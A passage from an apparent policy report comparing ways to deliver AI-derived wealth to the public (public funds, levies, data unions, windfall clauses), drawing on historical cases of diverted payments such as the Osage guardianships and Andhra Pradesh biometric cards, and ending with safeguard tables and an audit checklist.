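**Non-voting shares** would give the public the same claim on profits without seats on the board. A president would gain much less by packing the commission, and suppliers would have no government directors to court. But the fund could not press for a dividend or resist a deal that favoured the founders, so the law would have to guarantee it the same dividend per share as other owners and a veto over changes to its own rights. Non-voting shares would not reduce the government's interest in high share prices, and they would remove the power to say no that Sanders offers in exchange.

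**An index fund** would hold small stakes in thousands of companies, bought with tax revenue or the proceeds of gradually selling the AI shares. If AI companies made up 30 per cent of the fund and their share prices halved while others held steady, the fund would lose 15 per cent and the payment would fall from $1,023 to about $870. A safety rule for AI would barely affect the fund. But the public would also gain less from AI's success. If AI shares doubled and other prices held steady, the index fund would rise by 30 per cent, while the Sanders fund would double. This is a serious drawback if the fund is meant to compensate people who lose their jobs to AI, because payments would be smallest relative to AI's profits when people needed them most.

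**Individual accounts** make diversion much harder, because families can check each child's balance. Until September's rule change, money in Trump Accounts went into index funds, whose fees the law caps at 0.1 per cent. But the accounts cover only about 60 million children. A translator who loses her job at 45 would get nothing unless she had a child with an account, and even then she could not spend the money.

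The gifts are also small compared with the Sanders payout. At October's price, a one-time gift of two SpaceX shares was worth about $296. Even if Gerstner's $100 billion arrived and were split equally among 60 million accounts, each would receive about $1,670, less than two years of the payments Sanders promises.

Gifts of shares make the donor an intermediary again. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, has pledged a share to each of more than two million children in lower-income areas, especially those near her home in central Texas. Brady (2026) notes in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?* that SpaceX has faced lawsuits and protests there. The children cannot refuse the shares, and they cannot sell them for five years, even if the price collapses. Millions of families would therefore have a reason to want lenient treatment for one company. Donors must also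 send the shares through a charity or a government, and the Treasury has to approve the gift.

Taxpayers bear part of the cost of donated shares. Lake explains that a donor who first gives the shares to a private foundation can generally deduct their full market value, within limits, and avoid tax on the gain. The deduction could save a rich donor up to about $35 in income tax for every $100 given. An accurate estimate of what the public receives would subtract that amount.

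**An ordinary tax** on AI companies' profits would need no commission, fund managers or board seats. It would be the easiest design to audit until the money reached the Treasury, and the hardest afterwards, because the money would be mixed with other revenue. Earmarking the tax for an equal payment would help, though Congress could still repeal the earmark. A 20 per cent surcharge would raise the $350 billion needed to pay everyone $1,000 only if AI companies' profits reached $1.75 trillion a year, so it could not fund that payment soon either. A company that made losses would pay nothing under the tax and probably no dividend to the Sanders fund, but the fund would still own half the company if profits came later.

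## Delivering payments to people and across borders

Every scheme that pays individuals ends with a list of names and the sum due to each. By then the deductions and allocation are complete, so only w, the last term of the delivered share formula, can still reduce what people get. The loss can be very large if somebody else has the right to hold their money.

### Guardians for the Osage

When the US Congress divided the Osage reservation in Oklahoma into private plots in 1906, the tribe kept common ownership of the oil and gas underneath. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received a headright, an equal, inheritable share of the income. By 1925 one headright paid about $13,000 a year, several times what most American families earned.

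The allocation rule was very simple, but the losses came after the money was divided. In 1921 Congress capped payments at $1,000 a quarter for Osage adults whom officials had not certified as competent. The county court appointed guardians to manage the money of many of them, usually local white lawyers, bankers and merchants. According to David Grann's history *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017), people of wholly Osage descent almost always had a guardian and people of mixed descent rarely did.

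Guardians could send their wards to shops that paid them a commission, or sell the wards their own goods. One guardian bought a car for $250 and sold it to his ward for $1,250. Grann cites a government study estimating that guardians took at least $8 million directly from their wards' accounts before 1925. That total probably excludes overpriced cars, because the accounts would show an ordinary purchase.

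Swindlers followed the oil money, and the spending limit may have protected some people from them. But the court chose guardians from the merchants and lawyers who stood to gain from their wards' spending. An Osage who objected had to persuade the same court, after the authorities had declared him unfit to handle money.

Some white residents married into Osage families and had their Osage relatives killed to inherit their headrights. At least two dozen Osage died violently or in suspicious circumstances in the early 1920s. In 1925 Congress barred non-Osage people from inheriting headrights from anyone of half or more Osage descent. The US government paid the tribe $380 million in 2011 to settle claims that it had mismanaged the trust funds.

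### Accounts that nobody could reconstruct

The government also held money for individual Native Americans elsewhere. Under an 1887 law, it divided many reservations into family plots but kept legal title as trustee. It leased the plots for grazing, timber and oil, and was supposed to pay the rent into an account in each owner's name. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker and former treasurer of the Blackfeet tribe in Montana, sued on behalf of the account holders, about 300,000 people by the government's count. She first asked for a statement of what the government had collected and paid.

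The government could not produce one. In 1999 the judge ruled that it had breached its duties as trustee and held two cabinet secretaries in contempt for failing to hand over records. In 2001 a security firm working for a court investigator broke into the computer system that stored the accounts and opened one in the investigator's name. The judge then ordered the Interior Department to disconnect its systems from the internet.

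Some of the disorder came from the cost of small accounts. When an owner died, the heirs inherited shares in the whole plot, and after several generations a plot could have hundreds of owners. In 1987 the Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot that earned $1,080 a year for 439 owners, a third of whom were each due less than five cents a year. Officials estimated that administering the plot cost $17,560 a year, about 16 times its income.

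Without records, the two sides could not agree on how much was missing. The plaintiffs' highest estimate was $176 billion, including interest. Interior officials maintained that the transactions they had reconstructed contained few errors. A judge awarded $455.6 million in 2008, but an appeal court overturned the award.

The parties settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, and Congress approved the agreement the next year. Only about $1.5 billion went into a fund to compensate the account holders, and the lawyers took $99 million of that. The other $1.9 billion was mainly for buying fractional shares of land from willing owners and transferring them to the tribes. Payments of $1,000 each began in December 2012, 16 years after Cobell sued and a year after she died, and most account holders later received a second sum.

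### Gas royalties without a list of owners

Papua New Guinea began exporting liquefied natural gas in May 2014, before it had settled which clans owned the land above the gas. The law required the government to identify the landowners and entitled them to royalties. The anthropologist Michael Main, who had done fieldwork in the area, reported in *On Shaky Ground* (2018) that landowners around the main gas field at Hides were still waiting for their royalties four years after the first shipment. His publisher, Jubilee Australia, campaigns against the harm such projects do, but the government did not dispute that it was holding royalties until it had identified the owners.

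The Huli people, who live around Hides, trace their descent through both parents, so one person may have claims in several clans. Any list of owners will therefore leave out people with a reasonable claim. Officials had good reason to hesitate, because paying the wrong clan could start a fight and they would be unlikely to get the money back. But the landowners bore all the harm from the delay, and a partial payment would have reduced it. The administrator of the Anthropic book settlement, for example, paid owners of undisputed works first and left the others for a later round.

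### Seeing the account and dismissing the agent

In all three cases the recipients could not see the full accounts or dismiss whoever held the money. The Osage knew what a headright paid each quarter, but not what their guardians did with it, and they could not choose another guardian. The Cobell plaintiffs could not leave their trustee or trust its statements. Some of the Papua New Guinean landowners protested, but no other body could release their royalties.

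Some people, including young children and adults with severe dementia, would also need agents to receive a dividend from AI profits for them. The American Social Security system has more than five million such agents, called representative payees, and many are relatives. An individual payee may not charge a fee, which removes the most obvious motive for seeking the job. The recipient can ask for a different payee, but the agency has to agree. The Osage court could have done more for its wards by refusing to appoint guardians who sold them goods than by limiting the wards' spending.

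### Fingerprints and cash in Andhra Pradesh

Most recipients don't need a guardian, but their money may still pass through local officials. From 2010, the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh tried to stop officials from claiming wages and pensions in other people's names. Under the old system, officials recorded who had worked on public job schemes, and the post office usually paid the wages. An official could add invented days of work and keep the pay. Under the new system, banks issued cards linked to the holder's fingerprints. A bank's agent brought a card reader to the village, checked the fingerprints and paid in cash.

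Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar persuaded the state to randomise the order in which areas received the cards. *Building State Capacity* (2016) compares 112 subdistricts that got them early with 45 that got them later, which together had about 19 million people. Two years after the rollout began, the researchers asked households what they had received and compared the answers with official payment records, much as the Ugandan survey compared the grants sent to schools with what the schools received.

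| Job scheme | Areas without cards | Areas with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Wages that officials recorded but households did not report receiving | 30.7% | About 18% |
| Share that reached workers | 69.3% | About 82% |

Workers also waited six to ten days less for their wages and spent about 20 minutes less collecting each payment. Losses from pensions fell from about 6 to 3 per cent. The state spent no more on wages, so households' higher earnings came from money that had previously gone missing. The estimated yearly reduction in losses on the job scheme was about nine times the cost of the cards.

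These are averages for whole subdistricts, where only about half of payments used the new system by the time of the survey, so full coverage might have saved more. The researchers found no fall in the number of people who could use the schemes, but the state had let those without cards collect their money in the old way. Full coverage might have excluded some of them.

Officials who lost the income they had made under the old system complained about the cards, and the state considered dropping them. Most cardholders preferred the cards but had no comparable way to tell the government. The researchers' survey gave ministers the recipients' view, and the ministers kept the cards.

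The same researchers later found much worse results in Jharkhand, another Indian state, where the government required people buying subsidised grain to pass a fingerprint check, with few exceptions. In an experiment covering about 15 million people, the check alone did not reduce losses, and recipients who had not previously linked an identity number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less grain. Officials then used the new records to cut supplies to shops that should have had grain left over. Losses fell sharply, but so did the amount that genuine recipients got. The researchers estimated that 1.5 to 2 million people lost their benefits at some point during the reforms.

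The two states had different kinds of fraud. A fingerprint check stops an official from collecting another person's wages, but it does not stop a shopkeeper from handing a real customer four kilos and recording five. Manual labourers and old people may also have fingerprints too worn to read, and a village without a phone signal may have no working reader. If the agent can record a failed check as a refusal to collect, the agent has a new way to steal, so recipients need an alternative that the agent doesn't control.

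A cheaper method is to phone recipients and ask whether they were paid. In 2018 the Indian state of Telangana sent farmers cheques worth nearly $1 billion. Muralidharan, Niehaus, Sukhtankar and Jeffrey Weaver had officials in randomly chosen areas told that callers would ask farmers whether their cheques had arrived. The number of farmers who got nothing fell by 7.8 per cent, at a cost of 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered. The gain was small because most cheques were arriving anyway, but the method requires no new technology and excludes nobody from payment.

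### Between governments

A company or fund that wants to pay people in other countries often has no list of them and no legal power to check one. It can ask their government, which will then influence who is paid. Dennis and colleagues describe four ways to share AI's financial proceeds internationally:

- AI companies pay people abroad themselves or through a specialist such as GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households.
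- Governments tax AI profits and increase their foreign aid.
- Companies and governments finance a global fund that makes grants.
- A public body, perhaps run by several governments, buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends abroad. This adapts a proposal for an "AI Growth Bond".

The last three rely on public institutions. Companies have little incentive to give away money on a large scale, but governments can compel them to pay and already have agencies that pay benefits. However, voters may want the money spent at home, and in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

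Dennis and colleagues leave open whether the money should go to individuals or governments in recipient countries. Paying individuals means outsiders decide how to distribute resources within another country, which is harder to justify as the sums grow. Paying a government respects its authority but makes it easier for politicians to interfere. A donor government may also threaten to stop the payments unless the recipient changes a policy.

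Giving people access to AI instead of cash would not remove the intermediary. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of average yearly income in the poorest countries. At that price, a donor buying subscriptions for a million people there would pay OpenAI $240 million a year. Some of those people might value the service at far less than $240. Cash would let them choose what to buy, although officials could steal it more easily.

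### What aid records show

Foreign aid offers the best evidence on how much money a receiving government's elite may divert. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (2022), by Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers, uses the same kind of confidential bank data as the 2017 study of oil income and secret accounts. It compares World Bank payments to 22 heavily aid-dependent countries in each quarter from 1990 to 2010 with changes in those countries' deposits abroad.

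When a country received aid worth 1 per cent of its yearly national income, its deposits in havens such as Switzerland and Luxembourg rose by about 3.4 per cent, while its deposits in financial centres without strict secrecy did not rise. The increase in haven deposits averaged about 7.5 per cent of the aid. Wars, natural disasters and financial crises did not explain the pattern, and it remained in an analysis limited to payments that followed from commitments made years earlier.

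As in the oil study, the account holders are unknown, and some of the money may have been legitimate profit that an aid contractor hid from the tax authorities. The figure also measures only what reached secret accounts within the same quarter, so the remaining 92.5 per cent did not necessarily reach poor people.

The rate was higher in countries that relied most on aid, at about 15 per cent in the seven most dependent. A large AI fund could create even greater dependence. A yearly payment of $49 a head, the sum from the earlier windfall clause example, would equal 8 per cent of income in a country where people earn $600 on average. That is well above the 3 per cent of national income that defined the most dependent group. A fund that sent this money through treasuries could expect greater losses than the World Bank had, unless it had stronger controls.

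Paying people by phone bypasses the treasury, but the money can still be stolen. In 2022 the charity GiveDirectly lost about $900,000 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where some of its staff diverted payments meant for more than 1,700 poor families. The charity had relaxed a rule in a conflict area to let staff register SIM cards for recipients, so the same people could enrol a family and collect its money.

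### The Cali Fund

One international scheme, the Cali Fund, already asks companies to pay for data that they can copy freely. The countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity created it at a 2024 meeting in Colombia, and it opened in February 2025. Companies use public databases of genetic sequences from plants, animals and microbes to develop medicines, cosmetics and crops, and the fund asks them to share the proceeds with the countries and communities that protect those species. The Convention lists AI services related to genetic sequence data among the sectors that may benefit from using it.

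The suggested contribution is 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue. The two are equal at a profit margin of 10 per cent. A drug company with revenue of $10 billion and profit of $3 billion would owe $30 million based on profit or $10 million based on revenue, so if it were free to choose, it would pay on revenue. A company that made a loss would choose profit and pay nothing.

By 20 October 2026, the UN biodiversity fund had received $7,085 from three small firms, and two others had pledged $3,571 more, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The fund's designers had mentioned the possibility of $1 billion a year. Mongabay's *Indigenous leaders optimistic after resumed U.N. biodiversity conference in Rome* (2025) reports that industry lobbyists wanted the agreement to state that companies "may" contribute. Delegates chose "should",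 which is stronger but still leaves payment voluntary.

Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that a company may ask why it should pay if its competitors do not. An adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said no country had a law that encouraged contributions. Companies also wanted safeguards on how the fund would spend their money, and assurance that countries would not charge them again for the same data. The drug industry's international federation objects that the fund overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use the data. Landry thinks it is too early to call the fund a failure. A windfall clause that relied on companies' goodwill would also face the problem of competitors who do not sign.

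In October 2026, countries discussed how to pay out money that the fund did not yet have. The COP17 Presidency, which ran that month's conference in Armenia, wrote to ask ministers whether payments should begin or wait until the next conference in 2028. As a compromise, the president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would allow payments before then only if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it held. Countries approved all the major texts at the conference, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

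The table applies the draft's formula to the first $150 million, before running costs, which the fund must also cover.

| Recipients | Basis for dividing the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Governments of developing countries and economies in transition | Equal amounts | $15 million |
| The same governments | More for countries with lower income per person | $7.5 million |
| The same governments | An index of each country's biodiversity | $52.5 million |
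| Indigenous peoples and local communities in those countries | The country shares above | $67.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | Not specified | $7.5 million |

Half of the money is therefore for Indigenous peoples and local communities, to spend on needs they identify. But the formula divides most of that half among countries regardless of how many eligible people each has. If two countries each qualified for 2 per cent of the $67.5 million, each would get $1.35 million. That is $135 a head in a country with 10,000 eligible people, but less than 14 cents a head in one with 10 million. This may be reasonable if the payment is for protecting species, since a small community can look after a large forest, but it makes less sense as an income for the people who live there.

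The draft lets the money reach communities through national authorities, institutions the communities choose, or both, in line with national law. A government that does not recognise its Indigenous peoples could therefore insist on receiving the money for them. Seven of the 24 members of the fund's steering committee represent Indigenous peoples and local communities, 15 represent countries, and two come from UN bodies. The committee decides by consensus, so either the Indigenous members or a single government that wants to control the payments can block a proposal.

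Bypassing governments would not guarantee direct payment either. In 2021, governments and foundations pledged $1.7 billion to support the land rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities. *Foundations and Governments Pledged $1.7 Billion to Indigenous Land Protection* (2022) reports that roughly half of the first year's money went to international non-governmental organisations and about 7 per cent went directly to the communities' own organisations. The donors had paid out $2.35 billion by the end of 2025, but direct funding still lagged, according to Eco-Business' *Global forest rights funding grows, but direct access lags*.

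Large charities may have earned much of their share. Almost 80 per cent of the first payments supported technical help and training for Indigenous-led organisations, including the financial systems that donors require before funding a group directly. That spending should gradually make the charities less necessary, but in practice they also decide when a local organisation is ready to replace them. A donor could set the handover date in advance and pay for an independent assessment of whether the organisation is ready.

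## Comparing the schemes and choosing safeguards

The table compares the schemes by estimating how much of $1 billion would reach the intended recipients through each one. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because most of the schemes do not exist yet and some of the loss rates come from other programmes.

### The same $1 billion through each scheme

For each scheme, the high case combines favourable loss rates and the low case combines unfavourable ones. Private content deals serve as a baseline.

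| Scheme and case | Deductions | Undistributed money | Recipients' allocation | Delivery losses | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private deal, high | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | $500 million |
| Private deal, low | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Levy for authors, high | 5% | 15% | 67% | 0% | $538 million |
| Levy for authors, low | 25% | 40% | 50% | 15% | $191 million |
| Data union, high | 25% | 0% | 100% | 22% | $583 million |
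| Data union, low | 25% | 0% | 100% | 89% | $83 million |
| Windfall clause for displaced workers, high | 5% | 0% | 85% | 18% | $662 million |
| Windfall clause for displaced workers, low | 8% | 0% | 3.5% | 31% | $22 million |
| Public fund with equal dividend, high | 1% | 0% | 100% | 3% | $960 million |
| Public fund with equal dividend, low | 25% | 0% | 15% | 6% | $106 million |

The private deals are those of HarperCollins, which gave authors half, and Reddit, which gave nothing to the users who wrote its posts. The levy's high case uses the Mechanical Licensing Collective's (MLC's) running costs and unpaid share, and Germany's two-thirds minimum for authors. In the low case, two national societies each take a fee, 40 per cent of the money never reaches an owner, publishers get half of the rest, and agents take 15 per cent of the authors' half.

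The data union takes a 25 per cent commission and spends $10 on checking and paying each member. Each member's data sells for $60 a year in the high case and $15 in the low case. These figures are assumptions, because no data union has published accounts that would supply real ones.

Under the windfall clause, a company gives the money to governments to support people who lose their jobs to AI. In the high case, governments spend 85 per cent on that purpose, the minimum share required by the American opioid settlements. In the low case, they spend 3.5 per cent, the share of early tobacco settlement money that went to tobacco control. Delivery losses match those of the job scheme in Andhra Pradesh, with fingerprint cards in the high case and without them in the low case. Fees match those of the MLC in the high case and the Anthropic settlement in the low case.

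For the public fund, the $1 billion is a year's return on its shares. In the high case a law reserves all of it for dividends, while in the low case legislators decide how to use it, as they do in Alaska. Alaska drew $4.0 billion from its fund for this year's budget and dividend, according to *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (Alaska News, 2026). Nearly 600,000 residents each received a $1,000 dividend, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Those dividends total about 15 per cent of the draw. Someone who considers the state budget an equally proper use of the money would not count the other 85 per cent as lost.

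The losses in a low case would seldom all occur together, so the true ranges are probably narrower. The table also leaves out delay, such as a foundation holding the money for ten years before distributing any of it.

### Where each scheme loses most

In the levy's high case, administration costs $50 million, unpaid royalties come to $143 million and publishers receive $269 million. Judging the levy by its administration fee alone would miss about nine-tenths of the money that authors do not get.

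The next table shows the extra money, in millions of dollars, that would reach recipients in each low case if one rate at a time changed to its high-case value.

| Scheme | Lower deductions | Less undistributed money | Better allocation | Lower delivery losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private deal | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Levy for authors | 51 | 80 | 64 | 34 |
| Windfall clause | 1 | 0 | 517 | 4 |
| Public fund | 34 | 0 | 599 | 3 |

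Allocation causes the largest losses wherever someone has discretion over it. Cutting the windfall distributor's fee would add $1 million, while making governments spend the money on its stated purpose would add $517 million. The levy's losses are more evenly spread, with almost as much lost to fees as to the split with publishers.

The data union is an exception, because fees and payment costs account for its entire loss. In its low case, halving the commission would add $125 million and halving the $10 cost per member would add $333 million. Visible costs therefore matter a lot in any scheme that pays small sums to many people.

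The levy has a better low case than the other schemes only because the table assumes the law guarantees authors half. If the law instead paid whoever owned the copyright, a staff reporter would get nothing from the levy, just as she gets nothing from a private deal. Who holds the claim can therefore affect what authors receive more than all the levy's other losses combined.

Neither table accounts for exclusion. A levy that left out half of the authors whose work trained the models could still deliver 54 per cent, because the remaining authors would each receive twice as much.

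### The ranking depends on the goal

Suppose the $1 billion is for a country of 342 million people, including one million authors and two million workers who have lost their jobs to AI. An equal share would be $2.92. The table uses the high cases and assumes that authors and displaced workers are just as likely as other residents to be paid under another scheme. The middle column counts each payment only up to $2.92, since anything above that does not help to pay everyone the same.

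| Scheme | Goal: pay authors | Goal: pay every resident equally | Goal: support displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private deal | 50% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Levy for authors | 54% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Data union | 0.2% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Windfall clause | 0.2% | 0.6% | 66% |
| Public fund | 0.3% | 96% | 0.6% |

The public fund has the highest delivered share of any scheme, but it pays each author $2.81, the same as everyone else. The levy pays the average author $538 and most residents nothing. A politician who promised to compensate writers could set up a national dividend instead and truthfully report that 96 per cent of the money had reached its recipients.

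A designer who cares more about avoiding the low case than reaching the high one would also rank the schemes differently. In the low case, the levy delivers the most ($191 million), followed by the public fund ($106 million), the data union ($83 million) and the windfall clause ($22 million).

### Who has to act for a safeguard to work

Each safeguard reduces particular losses, and each relies on somebody to use it.

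| Safeguard | What it mainly protects | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on deductions | Money before distribution | A regulator with access to the accounts |
| Reserved share | The recipients' allocation | Whoever operates the account |
| Deadline for distribution | Speed of payment | A regulator |
| Fixed rule for unclaimed money | Undistributed money | Nobody, once the law sets the rule |
| Published accounts | Every stage | Recipients, journalists and auditors |
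| Recipients' votes | Fees and allocation | Many recipients |
| Formula in place of discretion | The recipients' allocation | A court, or voters |
| Competing agents | Fees and service | Recipients who are willing to switch |

Olson's account of large groups suggests that votes and competition will protect recipients least where each is owed little. A scheme that pays each person $20 a year should therefore rely mainly on rules that work without their attention.

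### Caps on deductions and reserved shares

A directive from the European Parliament and Council allows EU collecting societies to charge only for documented costs. The same limit applies to any other deduction for managing rights, so a society cannot avoid it by renaming a fee. A society also cannot spend the interest on members' money unless the members have approved that use. But it can still charge for wasteful spending if it documents the costs.

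A percentage cap is harder to interpret loosely. Kenya's benchmark is for a royalty-collecting society to pay out 70 per cent and keep no more than 30, but for years none met it. Music In Africa's *Kenya* reports that in 2025 the Kenya Association of Music Producers (KAMP) said it was the first to do so. Ghafla's *New Directive Raises Cost of Using Music in Political Campaigns* cites regulatory data from 2023 showing that artists had received only KSh 26 million of an estimated KSh 180 million in royalties, or 14 per cent.

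KAMP paid out only about $38,000 from two months of collections. If that was 70 per cent of what it collected, KAMP had roughly $16,000 to run a national society for those two months. A society on that budget can stay under a cap by giving up on the recipients who are hardest to find.

Suppose a collecting society spends 10 per cent of a $1 billion levy on administration and leaves 15 per cent of the rest unpaid, so it pays out $765 million. A new 5 per cent cap on administration forces it to close the team that searches for people it owes, and the unpaid share rises to 25 per cent. Its published fee has halved, but it pays out only $712.5 million. Lawmakers could exempt search costs from the cap and require a separate budget for them, but the society would then have a reason to classify other spending as searching.

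Kenya has since moved from a target to a reserved share. In October 2025 its regulator, the Kenya Copyright Board, licensed KAMP and one other society for a year. *KECOBO Board of Directors’ Resolution on Collective Management Organizations (CMOs) Licensing* (2025) required, as one condition, a trust account with joint signatories that automatically sets aside 70 per cent for artists. A society cannot overspend this share because it never enters the society's own account. But KAMP also represents the producers who own recordings, so the rule will protect performers only if it defines "artists" to exclude those producers or divides the 70 per cent between the two groups.

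The clearest evidence that the split matters comes from Germany, where ending the publishers' flat share was worth about €25 million a year to authors. Publishers can offset a reserved share by paying smaller advances, and a government can do so by cutting its own spending on the same purpose. Authors must also be unable to waive their reserved share, or publishers will take it back through their standard contracts.

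### Deadlines and unclaimed money

Fewer than half of the societies surveyed said they had paid out more than 90 per cent of the money within the EU's nine-month deadline, according to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Directive 2014/26/EU* (2021). The societies blamed late licence fees, missing usage data and difficulty identifying owners. The directive allows delays caused by missing data or unidentified owners, so a society with poor records can miss the deadline lawfully. Most rightsholders surveyed did not seem to mind the wait.

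A deadline can also come too soon. The MLC's unpaid royalties for 2021 fell by almost half over four years of further searching. A cut-off after one year would have given the money matched in those years to other people. American law lets the MLC start distributing unmatched royalties after three years, but the Copyright Office advised waiting at least five, according to Billboard's *Copyright Office Recommends MLC's Distribution of Pre-2021 Unmatched Royalties Not Occur*. A levy could set a short deadline for paying known owners and a much longer one for finding the rest.

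After that, somebody must receive the remaining money. The Commission reports complaints that some EU countries reserve it for certain rightsholders, on discriminatory criteria. The MLC will instead share its own in proportion to earnings, according to its *Looking Ahead* (2026). Under a fixed rule like this, nobody can steer the money to a favourite cause, but the large publishers on the MLC's board gain most when the search for rightsholders fails.

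An equal split would weaken that motive. The MLC has nearly 90,000 members, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC’s designation*, so dividing the $81.9 million left from 2021 equally would give each about $900. A publisher that earned a fifth of all royalties would get $16 million under the proportional rule, so an equal split would leave it with far less to gain from a poor search. It could register dozens of subsidiaries as members to collect more shares, but the MLC could prevent this by counting companies under common ownership as one member. An equal split would pay some small members more than they could plausibly be owed, but the proportional rule also pays people who are not owed the money.

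### The Ugandan newspaper campaign

The best-known evidence that publicity protects money from capture comes from Uganda, where the first tracking survey had found that most of a school grant never reached the schools. From the end of 1997, newspapers published how much the government sent each district and when. *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2005) compared the same schools before and after publication began. The average school received 24 per cent of its grant in 1995 and 82 per cent in 2001, while the median school went from nothing to 82 per cent. About 30 per cent of schools still received less than two-thirds of their grant in 2001.

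A rise over time cannot show what caused it, so Reinikka and Svensson compared schools at different distances from the nearest newspaper outlet. Headteachers closer to an outlet knew more about the grant formula and payment dates, and their schools gained more.

A careful reanalysis by Kuecken and Valfort (2015), *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*, supports the result. It found that distance from a newspaper seller made no detectable difference before the campaign and a clear one afterwards. They estimated that a school ten kilometres from a seller gained about 16 percentage points less than a school next door to one. When they adjusted for richer districts being closer to newspapers, the gap narrowed to 9 points and was no longer statistically significant. They also confirmed a rise in enrolment, though only with a better measure than the 2005 paper used, and found no support for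 its claim that pupils learned more.

In 2007 Hubbard challenged the popular story that newspapers alone defeated corruption. The government had also changed how it paid districts, abolished school fees and accepted conditions from donors. Hubbard reports that schools with access to newspapers improved by 13.8 points more than schools without, about a quarter of the total rise of 58 points. In 2004 Reinikka and Svensson had suggested that the newspaper campaign explained nearly three-quarters of the improvement. They later dropped the figure, and Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind it.

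The quarter is not a reliable estimate either. It may be too low, because schools without newspapers could learn about the grant from the radio and public notice boards, or too high, because schools near newspapers had other advantages. Still, the evidence supports the modest conclusion that publicity helped where people could read it, alongside reforms that made the money easier to track.

The effect may also fade. Hubbard cites signs that public interest declined after a few years and that parents had less reason to check the accounts once they no longer paid fees. For a related building grant, disclosure worked only in communities that were literate and assertive enough to complain, and officials could buy off very poor ones. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Combating Corruption in Uganda or Merely Displacing it* (2015) raises the possibility that reducing losses in one part of the budget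 increased them in another, although it describes bloated government payrolls as less harmful than schools without textbooks.

A Ugandan headteacher could check the grant by multiplying the number of pupils by a published rate. Authors could check their levy payments in the same way only if the formula used figures they could see. In the Anthropic settlement, notices that showed each author what others had claimed for the same book exposed many mistakes. Such notices cost little and do not reveal anyone's total income to the public.

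Published totals are less useful. The MLC's *May 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026) explains why the collective now lists some unpaid royalties as "in dispute" rather than "on hold". A less open intermediary could move money between categories without explanation, so that its totals could not be compared from year to year. The European Commission found that societies' annual reports differ too much in detail for easy comparison. A compulsory standard form would fix this.

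### Votes and competing agents

In a European Commission survey, most rightsholders felt able to take part in their society's decisions, but only about half were positive about its accountability and their own influence. Some complained that boards made important decisions without consulting members, and others that voting rules limited the influence of small members, as SGAE's did. Elections cost little to run, but they can lend approval to a board's decisions even when few recipients voted. A stronger rule would require a separate majority of authors for any change that reduced the authors' share.

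Competition depends on recipients leaving, and few do. Over four years, 3 per cent of the rightsholders surveyed withdrew all their rights from their society and 6 per cent withdrew some. Many may have stayed because they were satisfied, since 74 per cent thought their society acted in rightsholders' best interests when collecting and distributing royalties. But some had no other society to join, and leaving could take more than a year.

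Competing agents can also make a market worse. *IP and Music in Kenya* (Koros, Mulindwa and Nzuki, 2025) describes how a 2014 law brought two new collecting societies into a market that one had dominated. Overlapping rights, conflicting tariffs and lawsuits followed. In 2024 the regulator tried to return to a single society, but a tribunal and then the High Court restored several. Agents that can choose their clients may also leave the least profitable ones to others.

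The United States uses one collective, the MLC, but reviews its appointment about every five years. In 2026 the Copyright Office kept the MLC in place and recommended that it disclose more about its matching rates and investments, according to Music Business Worldwide. The next review should begin in January 2029. The threat of replacement is weak if a rival would have to rebuild the records, so the law should give any successor the right to take over the database.

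### Formulas in place of discretion

A formula removes discretion only if somebody can enforce it. Alaska has a formula for its dividend, but the legislature still withholds part of what the formula would pay. The campaigner Keithley (2026) calculates in *Once you see the math on this, you can’t unsee it* that these cuts take 2.5 times as large a share of income from middle-income households as from the richest fifth.

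Legislators have a strong reason to take the money. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts the fund's contribution at about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. A formula in an ordinary law will seldom survive that pressure. A compromise between an ordinary law and a constitutional guarantee would let legislators suspend the formula by a two-thirds vote, one year at a time, and repay the money later.

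People can also manipulate a formula's inputs, as SGAE's members did with night-time music and as anyone with an AI system could do under a levy that paid per work.

### A checklist

| Question | Documents that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Whom does the scheme exist to pay, and can they sign the claim away? | The law or trust deed, and the industry's standard contracts |
| Who is left out? | The eligibility rules, and a count of the works or people they exclude |
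| How much did payers put in, and what came out before distribution? | Payers' invoices, and the collector's audited accounts, including interest on money held |
| How much is unpaid, for how long and why? | A breakdown of unpaid money by year and cause |
| Who receives unclaimed money, and do they oversee the search? | The distribution rules, and a list of board members with their companies' receipts |
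| Who chose the allocation rule, and who would have gained from another? | Minutes and voting records, with a calculation of payments under each rule considered |
| Who can suspend the payments or change the rule? | The constitution, statutes or contract, and any past overrides |
| What did recipients actually get? | Bank or royalty statements from a random sample that includes people who never claimed |
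| Did their other income, or other spending on the same purpose, fall? | Contracts and budgets from before and after the first payment |
| Can recipients replace the agent? | Notice periods, the terms of any periodic review and the number of people who have left |
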